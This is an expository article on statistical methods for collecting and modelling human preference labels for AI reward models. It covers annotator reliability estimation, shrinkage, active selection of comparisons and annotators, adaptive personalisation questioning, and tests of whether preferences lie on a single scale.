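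The payment rule also affects annotators' effort. If they earn a bonus for passing a test, more checks make the result more predictable, so they can reduce their effort until they are only just confident of passing. The company can instead pay in proportion to the share of checks passed. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare both rules with an ideal in which the company sees quality directly. Ignoring constant factors, increasing the checks from 100 to 400 cuts the company's shortfall from that ideal to 25% of its original size with proportional pay, but only to about 44% with the bonus.

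### Estimating skill without an answer key

A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate observers' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. Their method estimates the answers from the observers' reports, uses those answers to estimate how often each observer is wrong, and then revises the answers by giving more weight to the more accurate observers. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

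Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues published in 2013, brought this approach to comparisons. It gives each annotator a probability q of reporting the choice that the Bradley–Terry model would produce, and a probability 1 − q of reporting the opposite:

P(A preferred to B) = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), where p = σ(s(A) − s(B))

An annotator with q = 0.5 answers at random, and one with q = 0 reverses every choice. The attention model uses the same equation with q = (1 + η)/2. Crowd-BT also chose each comparison and its annotator together, ten years before most of the work on reward models.

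Models with a discrimination parameter allow a similar method, which alternates between estimating the scores and estimating each annotator's β. This works because the log-odds of a choice are β times the score gap. Suppose one annotator prefers A to B 88% of the time and another 73%. Their log-odds are 2 and 1, so the first annotator's β is twice the second's, whatever the gap is. *Relatively Rational* (2024) develops a method that recovers these ratios from ordinary choices, with no calibration questions, if all annotators share the same underlying scores.

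The estimates need a lot of data. With a gap of 1 and a true β of 1, each label supplies about 0.2 units of information about β. Reaching a standard error of 0.2 therefore takes about 127 labels from one annotator, even if the scores are already known. After ten labels, the standard error is 0.7.

### Borrowing from other annotators

With so few labels per person, it helps to pull each person's estimate towards the average. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied this approach, called shrinkage, to ratings. PEBS takes a finished reward model and fits a line for each rater that converts the model's score into that rater's grade. The offset of the line represents leniency, and its slope shows how much the grade rises with the score. The final estimate is a weighted average of the rater's own value and the population's, with a weight on the rater's own value of

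τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is the true variance between raters and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. If the two are equal, the estimate moves halfway to the average. If V is four times as large, it moves 80% of the way.

Raj tested PEBS on PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries graded chatbot responses from 0 to 100. For 1,394 raters, it predicted new grades with 8.58% less error than a single line fitted to everyone. On PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the reduction was 9.66%. PEBS needed five ratings per person to beat the single line and did worse than it with three. Separate lines without shrinkage needed 20 ratings per person to beat it.

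Most of the improvement on PRISM came from the offsets. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, while adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. Offsets cancel when two responses are compared, so PEBS should help much less with pairwise data. It left the accuracy of pairwise predictions unchanged at 68.34%, because a line with a positive slope can't change which of two responses a rater is predicted to prefer. On MultiPref, a dataset of ordinal preferences, it reduced the error by only 0.47%.

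PEBS also made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. Shrinkage is most likely to hurt people who really are unusual and have given few ratings. Raj recommends a separate audit for minority raters. Demographic averages wouldn't solve the problem, because only gender, of six characteristics, had a statistically reliable link with the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variance.

### Is the most consistent annotator the most informative?

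It seems obvious that a developer should always ask the annotator with the highest β, but the formula for Fisher information shows otherwise. If two responses have a score gap d, one answer supplies

β²p(1 − p), where p = σ(βd)

units of information about d. A higher β increases the first factor but pushes p towards 1, which shrinks the rest.

| Annotator's β | Gap of 0.25 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
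|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | **0.05** |
| 2 | 0.94 | **0.42** | 0.01 |
| 4 | **3.15** | 0.28 | 0.0001 |

For any given gap d, a comparison is again most informative about the size of the gap when βd is about 2.4. An annotator with a very high β picks the better response every time, which shows that it is better but not by how much, because the size of the gap is estimated from how often annotators make mistakes.

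Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found the same effect in simulations. (Papers on this question often call annotators "teachers" and β their "rationality".) A high β was best when the learner's beliefs about the gap were broad or centred on zero. A lower β was best when the learner already knew which option was better and roughly how large the gap was. In a simulated restaurant recommender with 21 teachers, choosing the teacher expected to be most informative worked better than always asking the most rational one, and the ideal β fell as learning went on.

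They say that less rational teachers are "often" more informative, but this depends on the scale of the simulation. With the ranges they used for restaurant features and weights, a typical reward gap is about 30. At that gap, even a teacher with β = 0.2, the lowest value above zero, picks the better restaurant 99.8% of the time. Nearly all the teachers therefore had a β far above the most informative value, so making more mistakes would have made their choices more informative.

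Two equally consistent annotators at the peak, where βd is about 2.4, would disagree on 15% of comparisons. Real annotators appear to make many more mistakes than that. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) cites three large projects in which annotators and researchers disagreed on between 23% and 37% of comparisons. This suggests that βd is usually below 2.4, where a more consistent annotator is also more informative. The exceptions would be comparisons in which one response is much better than the other, which a good selection rule tends to avoid.

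Less consistent annotators are also more useful only for estimating the size of the gap between two responses. If the developer only needs to know which response is better, as Zhao and Jun recommend, a single answer from a more consistent annotator (one with a higher β) is always at least as informative.

A lower price is a stronger reason to ask a less consistent annotator. But when the two options being compared are close, an annotator with half the β is better value only at less than a quarter of the price. Freedman and colleagues include such costs in a planning problem where, at each step, a system either acts on what it knows or pays to ask a particular teacher. In their main test, a program that recommends research papers could ask any of three professors, with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. The program made better recommendations when it chose which professor to ask than when it asked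 one at random.

They point out that the professor with β = 0.01 can be more informative than the one with β = 50, but this has little practical value here. For a relevance gap of 3, estimating the gap to within one unit would take about 40,000 answers from the noisier professor, and the simulations lasted only 1,000 steps. Much of the benefit probably came from not asking professors who answered more or less at random.

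### Choosing the comparison and the annotator together

Since the value of a comparison depends on who judges it, a program can choose both at once. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extend D-optimal design in this way. They give each annotator a separate β for each topic, so that someone can be reliable on economics and less so on music. For every possible combination of comparison and annotator, the program calculates

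gain in ln det = ln(1 + β²p(1 − p) xᵀΣx)

This is the earlier formula with β² added and p now depending on β. The program asks for the label with the largest gain, updates the weights, and repeats. Liu, Shi and Sun prove that, given enough labels, the resulting design is D-optimal.

They tested it in a simulation with 20 annotators, 10,000 candidate comparisons and a budget of 1,000 labels. They also tested it on PRISM, where they turned each person's grades into comparisons and chose 5,000 labels. They then used the trained reward model to pick one of the two to four responses to each question, and looked up the grade that response had received.

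| What the program chose | Error in the weights, simulation | Grade of picked response, PRISM, batches of 50 | Grade of picked response, PRISM, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (random) | 3.30 | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| Annotator only | 2.16 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Comparison only | 1.48 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Both | **1.25** | **69.7** | **69.8** |

In the simulation, choosing the comparison mattered more than choosing the annotator. On existing human labels from PRISM, choosing only the comparison did worse than random selection, while choosing both the comparison and the annotator produced a small gain, raising the average grade by 0.5 to 1 point out of 100. The "annotators" in the PRISM test were 14 groups of people rather than individuals.

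The method also requires β to be known in advance. For PRISM, Liu, Shi and Sun estimated β from preference data and then treated the estimates as exact. To fix the scale, they set β to 1 for every group on one of the 22 topics. Fixing one group's value would have been enough, so their choice adds the assumption that all groups are equally discriminating on that topic. A developer starting without labels would have to use part of the budget to estimate β.

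Liu, Shi and Sun also prove that the annotator with the highest β isn't always the most informative, and infer that legal questions shouldn't go only to lawyers. The theorem doesn't support that advice, because their model assumes that everyone has the same underlying rewards. Lawyers and non-lawyers can then differ only in how closely their choices follow those rewards. There may be good reasons to ask non-lawyers about legal answers, but justifying them would require a model in which people can value different things.

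### When dissent looks like error

The main objection to all these estimates of skill is that an annotator with a low β may hold a minority view rather than lack skill. Suppose half of a developer's comparisons test factual accuracy and half test caution, and every score gap is 2. All annotators prefer accurate responses. On caution, 70% prefer the more cautious response and 30% the less cautious one, and everyone follows their preference with the same consistency.

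A member of the minority agrees with the majority's scores 88% of the time on accuracy and 12% of the time on caution. The average is 50%, so the estimate of β is zero, the same as for someone who clicks at random. If the developer then ignores these annotators, the apparent preference for caution rises from 65% of choices to 88%, and the reward model will be trained as if a divided population nearly agreed.

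Active selection makes this worse. An annotator whose β is estimated at 0 seems to provide no information, so the program stops asking that person questions and never collects the answers that could correct the estimate. Adaptive pairing has the same problem when it avoids the comparison that would correct an inflated gap between two items.

The research on choosing teachers mostly sets this problem aside. Freedman and colleagues assume that teachers share the same values, and regard how to aggregate different values as an open problem outside their scope. Barnett and colleagues leave teachers with different reward functions to future research. In Coyne's terms, the assumption of shared values suits annotators who extend the designers' judgment but not those who represent the public.

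One way to address this is to measure carefulness without using other people's opinions. Showing annotators the same comparison twice does this, since the minority annotators in the example would repeat their answers and random clickers would not. Golden questions about facts would also show that the minority annotators are careful. Golden questions chosen for a reward model's high confidence are riskier, because that confidence may be just as high for a strong majority taste as for a fact.

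With a separate β for each topic, the minority in the example would have β = 1 for accuracy and β = −1 for caution, a pattern that carelessness can't easily explain. But Liu, Shi and Sun's model doesn't allow negative values, so it would set their β for caution to zero and still discard their answers on that topic.

The developer can also check whether different annotators make the same apparent errors. Two members of the minority would make the same choice on 79% of the caution comparisons, while two random clickers would agree on 50%. This check requires several annotators to judge the same comparisons, so it is worth paying for some overlap and sending a random share of comparisons to annotators whose estimated β is low.

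None of these checks determines how much weight a minority view should get. In their statistical survey, Liu and colleagues argue that the central question is whether to estimate an average preference, the preferences of a subgroup or an individual, or some robust compromise. A developer who wants an average should count careful dissenters as much as anyone else, while one who wants to serve each user needs to estimate what that user values.

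## Learning one person's values from a few questions

Few people will answer a hundred questions before they start using a chatbot. If a system gets only ten answers from someone, it has to base most of its predictions about them on other people's answers. For example, if users who want detailed explanations usually want worked examples too, the system can use a person's answer about detail to help predict whether they want worked examples.

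### From one answer to a whole profile

Such a system follows the adaptive testing loop described earlier. After each answer, it also predicts how the user would answer questions it hasn't asked, by averaging over its updated distribution of the user's traits.

Suppose every user belongs to one of two equally common types. A traditionalist has a 90% chance of saying that religion is important in their life and a 20% chance of saying that divorce is justifiable. For a liberal, the chances are 20% and 70%. Before asking any questions, the system predicts a 45% chance that a new user will say divorce is justifiable. If the user then says that religion is important, the probability that they are a traditionalist rises from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%, and the predicted chance that they will say divorce is justifiable falls to 0.82 × 20% + 0.18 × 70%, or 29%.

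Three systems from 2026 follow this procedure but describe users differently. VISTA, from Xu and colleagues, represents each user with a profile of 32 numbers. A neural network uses the person's survey answers to estimate each number and its standard deviation. VISTA chooses questions by the expected predictive information gain described earlier, which it estimates from 64 profiles drawn from this distribution. It stops when the best remaining question scores below a set fraction of the first question's score. A second network then converts the profile into a vector, which is added to the internal activations of Llama 3 8B, a small open language model, to shift its answers towards the user's.

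Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, use types, as in the example above, but 2,058 of them. Each type is a persona based on a real American who had answered more than 500 questions. For each persona, the language model GPT-5-mini estimated the probability of every possible answer to every survey question. If w is the probability that the user matches a given persona, the update and the prediction are

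new w ∝ old w × P(user's answer | persona)

P(answer to another question) = sum over personas of w × P(that answer | persona)

A developer who adds a new question can get these estimates from the language model without first collecting the hundreds of answers that calibration usually takes.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the third system, CAPE. For a particular task, CAPE estimates what a user wants in the response, such as humour, formal definitions or real-world examples. It learns a linear regression from the complete profiles of earlier users and uses it to predict each preference from the answers so far. In one example, if a user rejects a conversational tone, CAPE next asks about formal definitions, but if the user likes it, CAPE asks about humour.

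### Measuring one trait precisely is not enough

Xu's team compared VISTA with a conventional adaptive test, which places each person on a single trait and stops when the standard error falls below 0.30. Both predicted answers to questions they could not ask. The table shows each gain in accuracy as a share of the gain that a person's full answer history would give. For food, each figure is instead a share of the system's own gain from all 20 comparisons.

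| Data | VISTA: questions asked | VISTA: share of gain | One-trait test: questions asked | One-trait test: share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, 131 questions | 8.1 | 93.5% | 6.7 | 31.2% |
| PrimeX opinion survey, 33 questions | 8.4 | 62.5% | 9.6–10 | 58.3% |
| Synthetic food choices, 20 comparisons | 14.7 | 95.6% | 10.0 | 93.4% |

The one-trait test did badly on the World Values Survey, recovering 42.2% of the gain at the best of five stopping thresholds. The paper's appendix gives a lower best result of 34.8% after ten questions, up from 33.5% after one. Extra answers hardly helped, so the stopping rule wasn't the main problem. VISTA recovered 43.5% after one question and 70.1% after two.

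The standard error shows how precisely a test has measured a trait, not how well that trait predicts other answers. The survey covers 15 topics, from religion to trust in science, and a person's position on one scale leaves much of the variation in their answers unexplained. By contrast, on PrimeX, which covers Americans' views on medicine and risk and their general beliefs about the world, the median standard error never fell below 0.61, so the stopping rule never ended the test. Yet the test's predictions were statistically tied with VISTA's.

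The conventional stopping rule worked much better on the food data, where the standard error fell from 1.00 to 0.18. The rule took effect in 85% of cases according to the main text, or 60% according to the appendix. But the simulated users have two tastes, for spicy food and for vegetarian food, and one trait couldn't represent both. Even after all 20 comparisons, the one-trait test achieved only 74% of the gain available to a system that knew each user's true tastes, compared with 91% for VISTA.

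These shares can make the differences seem larger than they are. On the World Values Survey, VISTA was 1.65 percentage points more accurate than the one-trait test with its best threshold. If both shares refer to the same total, a full answer history improves accuracy by only about 3 points.

VISTA also loses a lot of information when it steers the language model. In a separate test with full answer histories, its value model predicted 78.9% of 73,288 survey answers correctly, while the steered language model predicted 64.9%. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 73%, and putting a person's answers in the prompt instead of steering scored 62.3%. On PrimeX, steering raised accuracy by 11.2 points where a user held a minority view but lowered it by 3.7 points where the user agreed with the majority. A developer could therefore have a good estimate of someone's values and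 still get a poorly personalised chatbot.

### Population model, extra dimensions or better questions

VISTA could beat a one-trait test because it better models how answers correlate across the population, has more dimensions, or asks better questions. The comparison doesn't separate these causes. Xu and colleagues argue that on the food data the difference must come from the choice of questions, since all the systems predicted equally well before asking anything. But the systems also differ in how they turn answers into predictions, and that difference can't affect their predictions until they have some answers.

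Wang and colleagues run more of the needed comparisons. They used answers from 88,459 people to 91 questions on values and beliefs, each with four possible answers. They reserved five questions as targets and let each method choose from the other 86. They estimated the item properties for the adaptive tests and the starting weights for the personas from more than 70,000 people's answers, and kept the other 17,692 people as test users.

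The table gives the log loss, which is the average of −ln(probability assigned to the answer the person gave). Lower is better, and assigning 25% to each of the four answers would score 1.386. At each step, greedy choice picks the question that should most reduce uncertainty about the targets, without planning further ahead. The designed fixed set uses the same criterion, but the program chooses the questions in advance and asks everyone the same ones.

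| Method | 5 questions | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | All 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personas, greedy choice | **1.019** | **1.006** | 1.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | **0.998** |
| Personas, designed fixed set | 1.039 | 1.020 | **0.991** | **0.977** | **0.981** | **0.998** |
| Personas, random questions | 1.033 | 1.022 | 1.015 | 1.010 | 1.005 | **0.998** |
| Adaptive test, three traits | 1.044 | 1.033 | 1.022 | 1.015 | 1.011 | 1.006 |
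| Adaptive test, one trait | 1.074 | 1.067 | 1.058 | 1.046 | 1.031 | 1.005 |

(These adaptive tests use the graded response model, an IRT model for ordered answers. Tests based on another such model did worse.)

After five questions, replacing one trait with three lowers the log loss by 0.030. Replacing the three-trait test with personas and random questions lowers it by another 0.011, and choosing the questions greedily lowers it by a further 0.014. The two extra traits therefore account for more than half of the total improvement of 0.055. This split understates the contribution of the personas, because that comparison used adaptively chosen questions for the three-trait test but random ones for the personas. The total improvement is also modest, raising the typical probability assigned to a person's real answer from 34% to 36%.

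With all 86 answers, the one-trait and three-trait tests do equally well, so the extra dimensions help only when there are few answers. The method also doesn't need thousands of personas. When Wang's team merged them into 50 types, the log loss after five greedy questions rose only from 1.003 to 1.012 in a sample of 10,000 people.

CAPE's results point more strongly to the population model. Bose's team tested it on medical, mathematical, social and commonsense problems, with five questions per user. They scored each final response by how well it matched the user's preferences, on a scale where 0% is a response written without preference information and 100% is one written from the user's complete profile. CAPE, which has about 12,000 parameters, averaged 80.8%, while an 8-billion-parameter language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions averaged 68.5%.

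However, a system that asked no questions and assumed everyone had average preferences scored 75.5%, and it beat the reinforcement-learning system on three of the four sets of problems. CAPE's five questions therefore added only about 5 points to this baseline. Most of its 12-point lead over the reinforcement-learning system came from that system scoring below the baseline. On the mathematics problems, the reinforcement-learning system asked every user the same questions, regardless of their answers.

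Bose and colleagues also removed parts of CAPE to see which ones mattered. Without the learned correlations between preferences, its responses stayed close to the population average however many questions users answered. With the correlations, five random questions closed 21% of the remaining gap, and five adaptively chosen ones closed 24%. Five adaptive questions did about as well as six random ones.

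The correlations matter so much because each user cares about only two to four of the 15 features that CAPE can ask about. If a user cares about three, five random questions will cover only one of them on average. The other four answers would contribute almost nothing without the correlations, which let even "no strong preference" help predict the rest of the profile.

Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, reached a similar result with a system that starts with no data at all. Simulated students arrive one after another, and each asks 24 questions. For each question, the system shows answers in two of six teaching styles, and the student picks one. Every comparison therefore has a cost, because the student has to read an answer that may not suit them. The researchers measured this cost as regret, the amount by which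 the two displayed answers fall short of the student's favourite. (They subtracted the part that no system could avoid.)

Regret rose by 29% to 31% when the system was stopped from learning about the population. Choosing pairs for what they would reveal, rather than showing the two styles that looked best, reduced regret by only 0.5%, which wasn't statistically significant. A single bell-shaped distribution of preferences worked as well as a mixture of several, provided that the system learned how much students vary. Assuming that everyone was close to one average type raised regret by 9% to 30%. As in Raj's work on raters, how much people vary determines how far a few answers should move the estimate of one person's preferences away from the average.

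Question choice matters more in Wang's study than in CAPE. With personas, five greedily chosen questions did slightly better than ten random ones, and ten greedily chosen questions did about as well as 30 random ones. A likely reason is that Wang's program picks from 86 questions to predict five answers, so most random questions have little to do with the targets. CAPE picks from only 15 and has to predict the whole profile, so almost any question helps. Adaptive choice should therefore be more useful to a developer who has a long, varied question bank and a narrow set of answers to predict, but it can't compensate for a poor model of the population.

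### How greedy questioning commits to the wrong profile

In Wang's results, greedy choice is best for the first ten questions, but the designed fixed set does better by 15. At 20 questions the fixed set reaches 0.977, better than asking all 86. More answers should not make predictions worse if the model is right, so some of the personas' answer probabilities must be wrong for these people.

The two-type example shows how this happens with a religious user who has a 70% chance of accepting divorce, a combination that neither type represents. The system asks three questions about religion, each with the same 90% and 20% probabilities as before, and the user truthfully gives the religious answer every time. The odds in favour of "traditionalist" are then 4.5³, or 91 to 1, and the predicted chance of accepting divorce is 21%. The answers have made the prediction worse, raising the expected log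 loss on the divorce question from 0.74 before any questions to 1.18.

The mistaken profile then affects which questions the system asks. Once the system puts the probability that the user is a traditionalist close to 1, it calculates that a question about family life would add little information, because the profile already predicts an answer. If more types are available, it will ask questions that distinguish one kind of traditionalist from another. Wang and colleagues argue that a fixed set avoids this because its questions don't depend on the early answers, so the user would still be asked about family life.

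Two other results support this explanation. When Wang's team generated artificial users from the personas themselves, so that the model was exactly right, greedy choice beat the fixed set at every number of questions below 86. They also tried overconfident personas, which each gave their most likely answer 90% of the time. A single answer that a persona didn't predict then made it 27 times less likely relative to a persona that did. With greedy choice, this version's log loss rose from 1.218 after five questions to 1.472 after all 86, which is worse than treating the four answers as equally likely.

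The crossover between 10 and 15 questions may not hold for other target questions. The researchers drew the five targets once and used them for everyone, so the designed set may have suited those five particularly well. Their standard errors cover variation between people but not between sets of targets.

One way to slow down commitment is to assume that some answers are mistakes. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (2025) estimates the weights a user puts on aspects of a response such as tone and safety. It looks for comparisons that split the current distribution roughly in half, and it changes the probability of choosing A to

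(1 − 2γ)σ(β w·x) + γ

where w is the list of weights, x is the difference between the two responses, and γ is a small constant. This is the inattention model from the previous section, with η = 1 − 2γ. However extreme the difference between the responses, one answer can't change the odds between two profiles by more than a factor of (1 − γ)/γ, which is 9 when γ = 0.1. In the paper's experiments, the estimates converged slowly or not at all without this change.

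For the religious user, the same change reduces the probability of "traditionalist" after three answers from 99% to 97%. The improvement is small because the answers weren't mistakes, and the list still has no type that fits this user.

Puech's team therefore reserve some probability for users unlike any seen so far. The reserved share is at least 20/(20 + n) after n users, which is a minimum of 20% after 80 users and about 5% after 350. They also use the population model only if it has predicted past users' choices better than a model that learns each user from scratch. In a simulation where users had nothing in common, the system without this check had 13% more regret than one that learned each user separately. With the check, the two had about equal regret.

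A developer could also combine the two kinds of questions in Wang's study by asking a few greedy questions first and then a fixed set that covers every important topic. None of these papers tested that combination.

### Tests with live people

Neither the three main systems nor the one from Puech's team has been tested by asking live people the chosen questions. For the two surveys in the VISTA study and the 17,692 people in Wang's study, the program looked up answers that people had already given. These are real answers, including careless ones, but people gave them during a long questionnaire and might respond differently to a short series of questions chosen for them.

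Simulated users provided the answers in VISTA's food test, in CAPE and in the tutoring study. Bose's team made its simulated users answer briefly and volunteer nothing. When the team tried more talkative ones, the reinforcement-learning system started referring to things the user had never said, and the simulated user accepted them. The team acknowledges that real users can also be inconsistent or change their minds, which its evaluation doesn't test.

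Psychologists and economists have tested adaptive questions on real people, but for much simpler preferences. In *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting using a Bayesian learning algorithm* (Ahn, Gu and colleagues, 2020), participants chose between a smaller sum of money now and $800 later. The researchers assumed that $800 after D days is worth 800/(1 + kD) today, where k measures impatience. Someone with k = 0.01 would value $800 in 100 days at $400 today. After each choice, the program selected the next amount and delay that should reveal the most about k and how consistently the person chose.

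They compared this with a staircase method, which takes seven delays one at a time and raises or lowers the immediate sum after every choice, in ever smaller steps. Each person took each test twice in one visit. This table shows how many choices each test took before its two estimates of impatience agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.9.

| Participants | Information-based choice | Staircase |
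|---|---|---|
| 58 students, first visit | 7 | Not reached in 42 |
| The same students, a month later | 6 | 39 |
| 35 patients with substance use disorders | 11 | 27 |
| 808 online workers | 11 | Not tested |

The staircase is also adaptive, so this comparison doesn't test adaptive questions against random ones. The advantage comes from a formula that links all the delays, so an answer about a one-month delay can help choose the next question about a one-year delay. Memory may also have increased the agreement, because participants often saw similar questions in both sessions. Agreement between visits a month apart levelled off at about 0.8, so a more efficient test didn't remove month-to-month differences.

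Ahn and colleagues describe two practical problems. The most informative choices are often the hardest, which can tire or frustrate people, and the program tends to repeat nearly the same question once it has a good estimate. They added some easy questions to reduce both. They also warn that the method needs a model that fits people's choices well. A formula with two parameters was good enough for choices about money and delays, but nobody has an equally simple formula for what people want from a chatbot.

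In *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population*, economists Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2018) used a similar method, called DOSE, to measure how a representative sample of 2,000 Americans weigh losses against gains. They used real payments and repeated the survey six months later. DOSE can recover from a mistaken answer because the mistake only makes the person's true value seem less likely, and later answers can correct this. A simpler method that discards half of the possible values after every answer can't recover, because a single mistake eliminates the true value.

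The researchers first tested DOSE on recorded choices from 120 laboratory participants who had each answered 140 questions. Twenty personalised questions captured most of the information in all 140. In the survey, DOSE was faster than the usual price lists, in which people make a choice on every row of a table, and its estimates of risk and time preferences were more stable over the six months. Price-list estimates were less stable for people who chose inconsistently, while DOSE estimates were equally stable for everyone. This suggests that some apparent changes in preference are measurement error. *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters*, a later paper on the method, reports that in simulations DOSE's estimates were about twice as accurate as those of established methods.

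The survey also shows the risk of building a population model from an unrepresentative group. Economists describe attitudes to losses with a number λ, which is 2 for someone who gives a loss twice the weight of an equal gain. Such a person would turn down an even chance of winning $15 or losing $10. Earlier studies, mostly of students, found typical values between 1.5 and 2.5. Chapman and colleagues' survey, published in 2024 as *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, found a median of 0.98 among Americans in general. DOSE itself didn't cause the difference, because studies that used it with students and other laboratory participants found a median of 1.99. If a developer learned the starting distribution from students, the system would begin by expecting most people to be far more averse to losses than they are, and would have to use some of its few questions to correct that.

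## When preferences do not lie on one scale

VISTA and the persona models describe each person with many numbers, but most methods covered so far use a single score for each response or a single trait for each person. If people's answers depend on more than one number, collecting more labels won't fix the model, and choosing the labels adaptively can change which response ranks highest.

### What a single scale requires

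A set of answers is unidimensional if one number per respondent, θ, is enough to explain them. The probability of a positive answer to each item must rise with θ, and answers to different items must be independent among respondents with the same θ (local independence).

The probabilities must rise with θ because otherwise an analyst could number every possible pattern of answers and call that number a trait, and any data would fit on one scale. For comparisons, the equivalent is the Bradley–Terry assumption that all annotators share one score for each response.

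The preferences of someone who weighs several qualities can still lie on one scale. If a person always gives accuracy twice the weight of brevity, the weighted sum is a single score. But if the weights depend on which responses are being compared, a single score may not be enough. Suppose someone picks whichever response is better on more of three qualities, and responses A, B and C have qualities (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3). This person picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, and no set of scores can reproduce those choices.

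A different failure occurs when each person is consistent but people disagree about the weights. Each person's choices then fit a scale, but the scales differ, and the pooled choices may not fit any single scale.

People may also prefer a middle position to either extreme, as with the length of an answer. If everyone had the same ideal length, closeness to that length would serve as the score. If ideals differ, the data need an ideal-point model, in which a person with ideal a scores a response at position x as −(x − a)². The log-odds of choosing A over B are then

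(x_B − a)² − (x_A − a)² = 2(x_A − x_B)(a − (x_A + x_B)/2)

This is a two-parameter item with discrimination 2(x_A − x_B), located halfway between the two responses. The usual two-parameter model can therefore estimate a person's ideal length from comparisons, even though no single ranking of the responses suits everyone. Asking people to approve or reject one response at a time works less well, because a rejection could mean the response was too long or too short.

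### Testing for one dimension

Factor analysis tests for a single dimension using the correlations between items. In a one-factor model, each item has a loading λ, the strength of its link to the trait, and the correlation between items i and j should be λᵢλⱼ. The analyst estimates the loadings and subtracts the predicted correlations from the observed ones. If the items about caution are still correlated after this, they share something that the single factor misses. IRT analysts run a similar check on individual answers. They compute the residual (y − p)/√(p(1 − p)) for each answer, where y is the answer (0 or 1) and p is the model's predicted probability of a 1, and look for groups of items whose residuals rise and fall together.

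High internal consistency is not a substitute for these tests. Its usual measure, Cronbach's alpha, depends only on the number of items k and their average correlation r (if the items are standardised):

alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Suppose a questionnaire has 20 items, ten about caution and ten about humour. Each item correlates at 0.5 with the others on the same subject and at zero with the rest. The average correlation is 0.24 and alpha is 0.86, which most researchers would consider good, but the questionnaire measures two unrelated traits. Factor analysis would find two equally strong factors.

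These methods work best when the same people answer the same items. Preference data rarely meet this condition, so researchers instead fit models with different numbers of dimensions and compare how well they predict answers left out of the fit. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) does this for Community Notes, where users of the social network X write and rate short corrections to other people's posts. The model gives each rater and each note a position on each dimension. The typical error on held-out ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.377 with no dimensions, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two, and 0.289 with three. The ratings therefore support two dimensions, since adding a third barely reduces the error.

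The share of variance that each axis explains would have been a poor guide to whether the axes reflect a real pattern. When Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled the ratings to remove any pattern, the two-axis model still split the variance evenly between its axes, but it predicted held-out ratings no better than a model with no axes.

### Disagreement that looks like a close call

Suppose half of the annotators choose A over B with probability 0.95, and the other half with probability 0.05. The pooled probability is 0.5, so a Bradley–Terry model gives the two responses equal scores. An entropy rule then gives the pair the highest possible rank, and the formula for Fisher information gives it the maximum value, 0.25 per label, even though every annotator has a clear preference. Extra labels only narrow the estimate around a score gap of zero, which describes none of the annotators. Zhao and Jun's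 rule, which drops a pair once the better response is clear, would never drop this one.

The same comparison is highly informative about the annotator. One answer raises the probability that the annotator belongs to a particular half from 50% to 95%. Each answer has 1 bit of entropy, and 0.29 bits would remain if the program already knew the annotator's half, so the answer provides 0.71 bits of information about which half it is. A developer who is learning individual tastes should therefore ask this question early, while one who wants a shared ranking will waste labels on it.

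Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, simulated such a case with two annotators, one who loves iced coffee and one who loves hot coffee. A model that assumed a single annotator learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither likes. The researchers then trained a language model on simulated choices by two annotators, one favouring short sentences and the other long ones, and it produced far more medium-length sentences than either would have written. When a single simulated annotator liked both short and long sentences, the language model learned to write both, so the failure came from pooling two people's choices rather than from preferences having two peaks.

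In the coffee example, Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two tastes without knowing who made each choice, but the same approach failed with the language model.

### How the choice of pairs can change the winner

Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A, and that nobody makes mistakes. A beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons, and B always beats C. Adding up each response's win rates gives 1.4 for B, 1.2 for A and 0.4 for C.

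The table shows the Bradley–Terry scores for three ways of collecting data, assuming unlimited labels and with A's score fixed at zero.

| Comparisons collected | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairs equally often | 0 | 0.31 | −1.24 | B |
| B–C one third as often as the others | 0 | 0 | −0.85 | Tie |
| Only A–B and A–C | 0 | −0.41 | −0.41 | A |

A rule that avoids predictable comparisons will soon drop the pair B and C, since everyone gives the same answer. If that pair appears less than a third as often as the others, the winner changes from B to A. Either winner is defensible, since A would beat either rival in a majority vote and B has the best average rank. A developer who adopts the rule to collect fewer labels is also choosing between these two standards, probably without noticing.

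The first row of the table follows from how the model is fitted. At the best fit, the slope of the log-probability in each score is zero. For response i, when all pairs appear equally often, this means

Σⱼ [share preferring i to j − σ(s(i) − s(j))] = 0

So each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If we also count half a win for each response against itself, every response faces the same opponents, and a higher score always means more predicted wins. The scores therefore rank the responses by their actual wins. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for annotators who differ in ways the model can't observe, and pointed out that ranking options by their average share of wins is the Borda count, a well-known voting rule. The result can contradict the pairwise choices. With equal sampling, the fitted scores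 imply that B beats A 58% of the time, though 60% of annotators prefer A.

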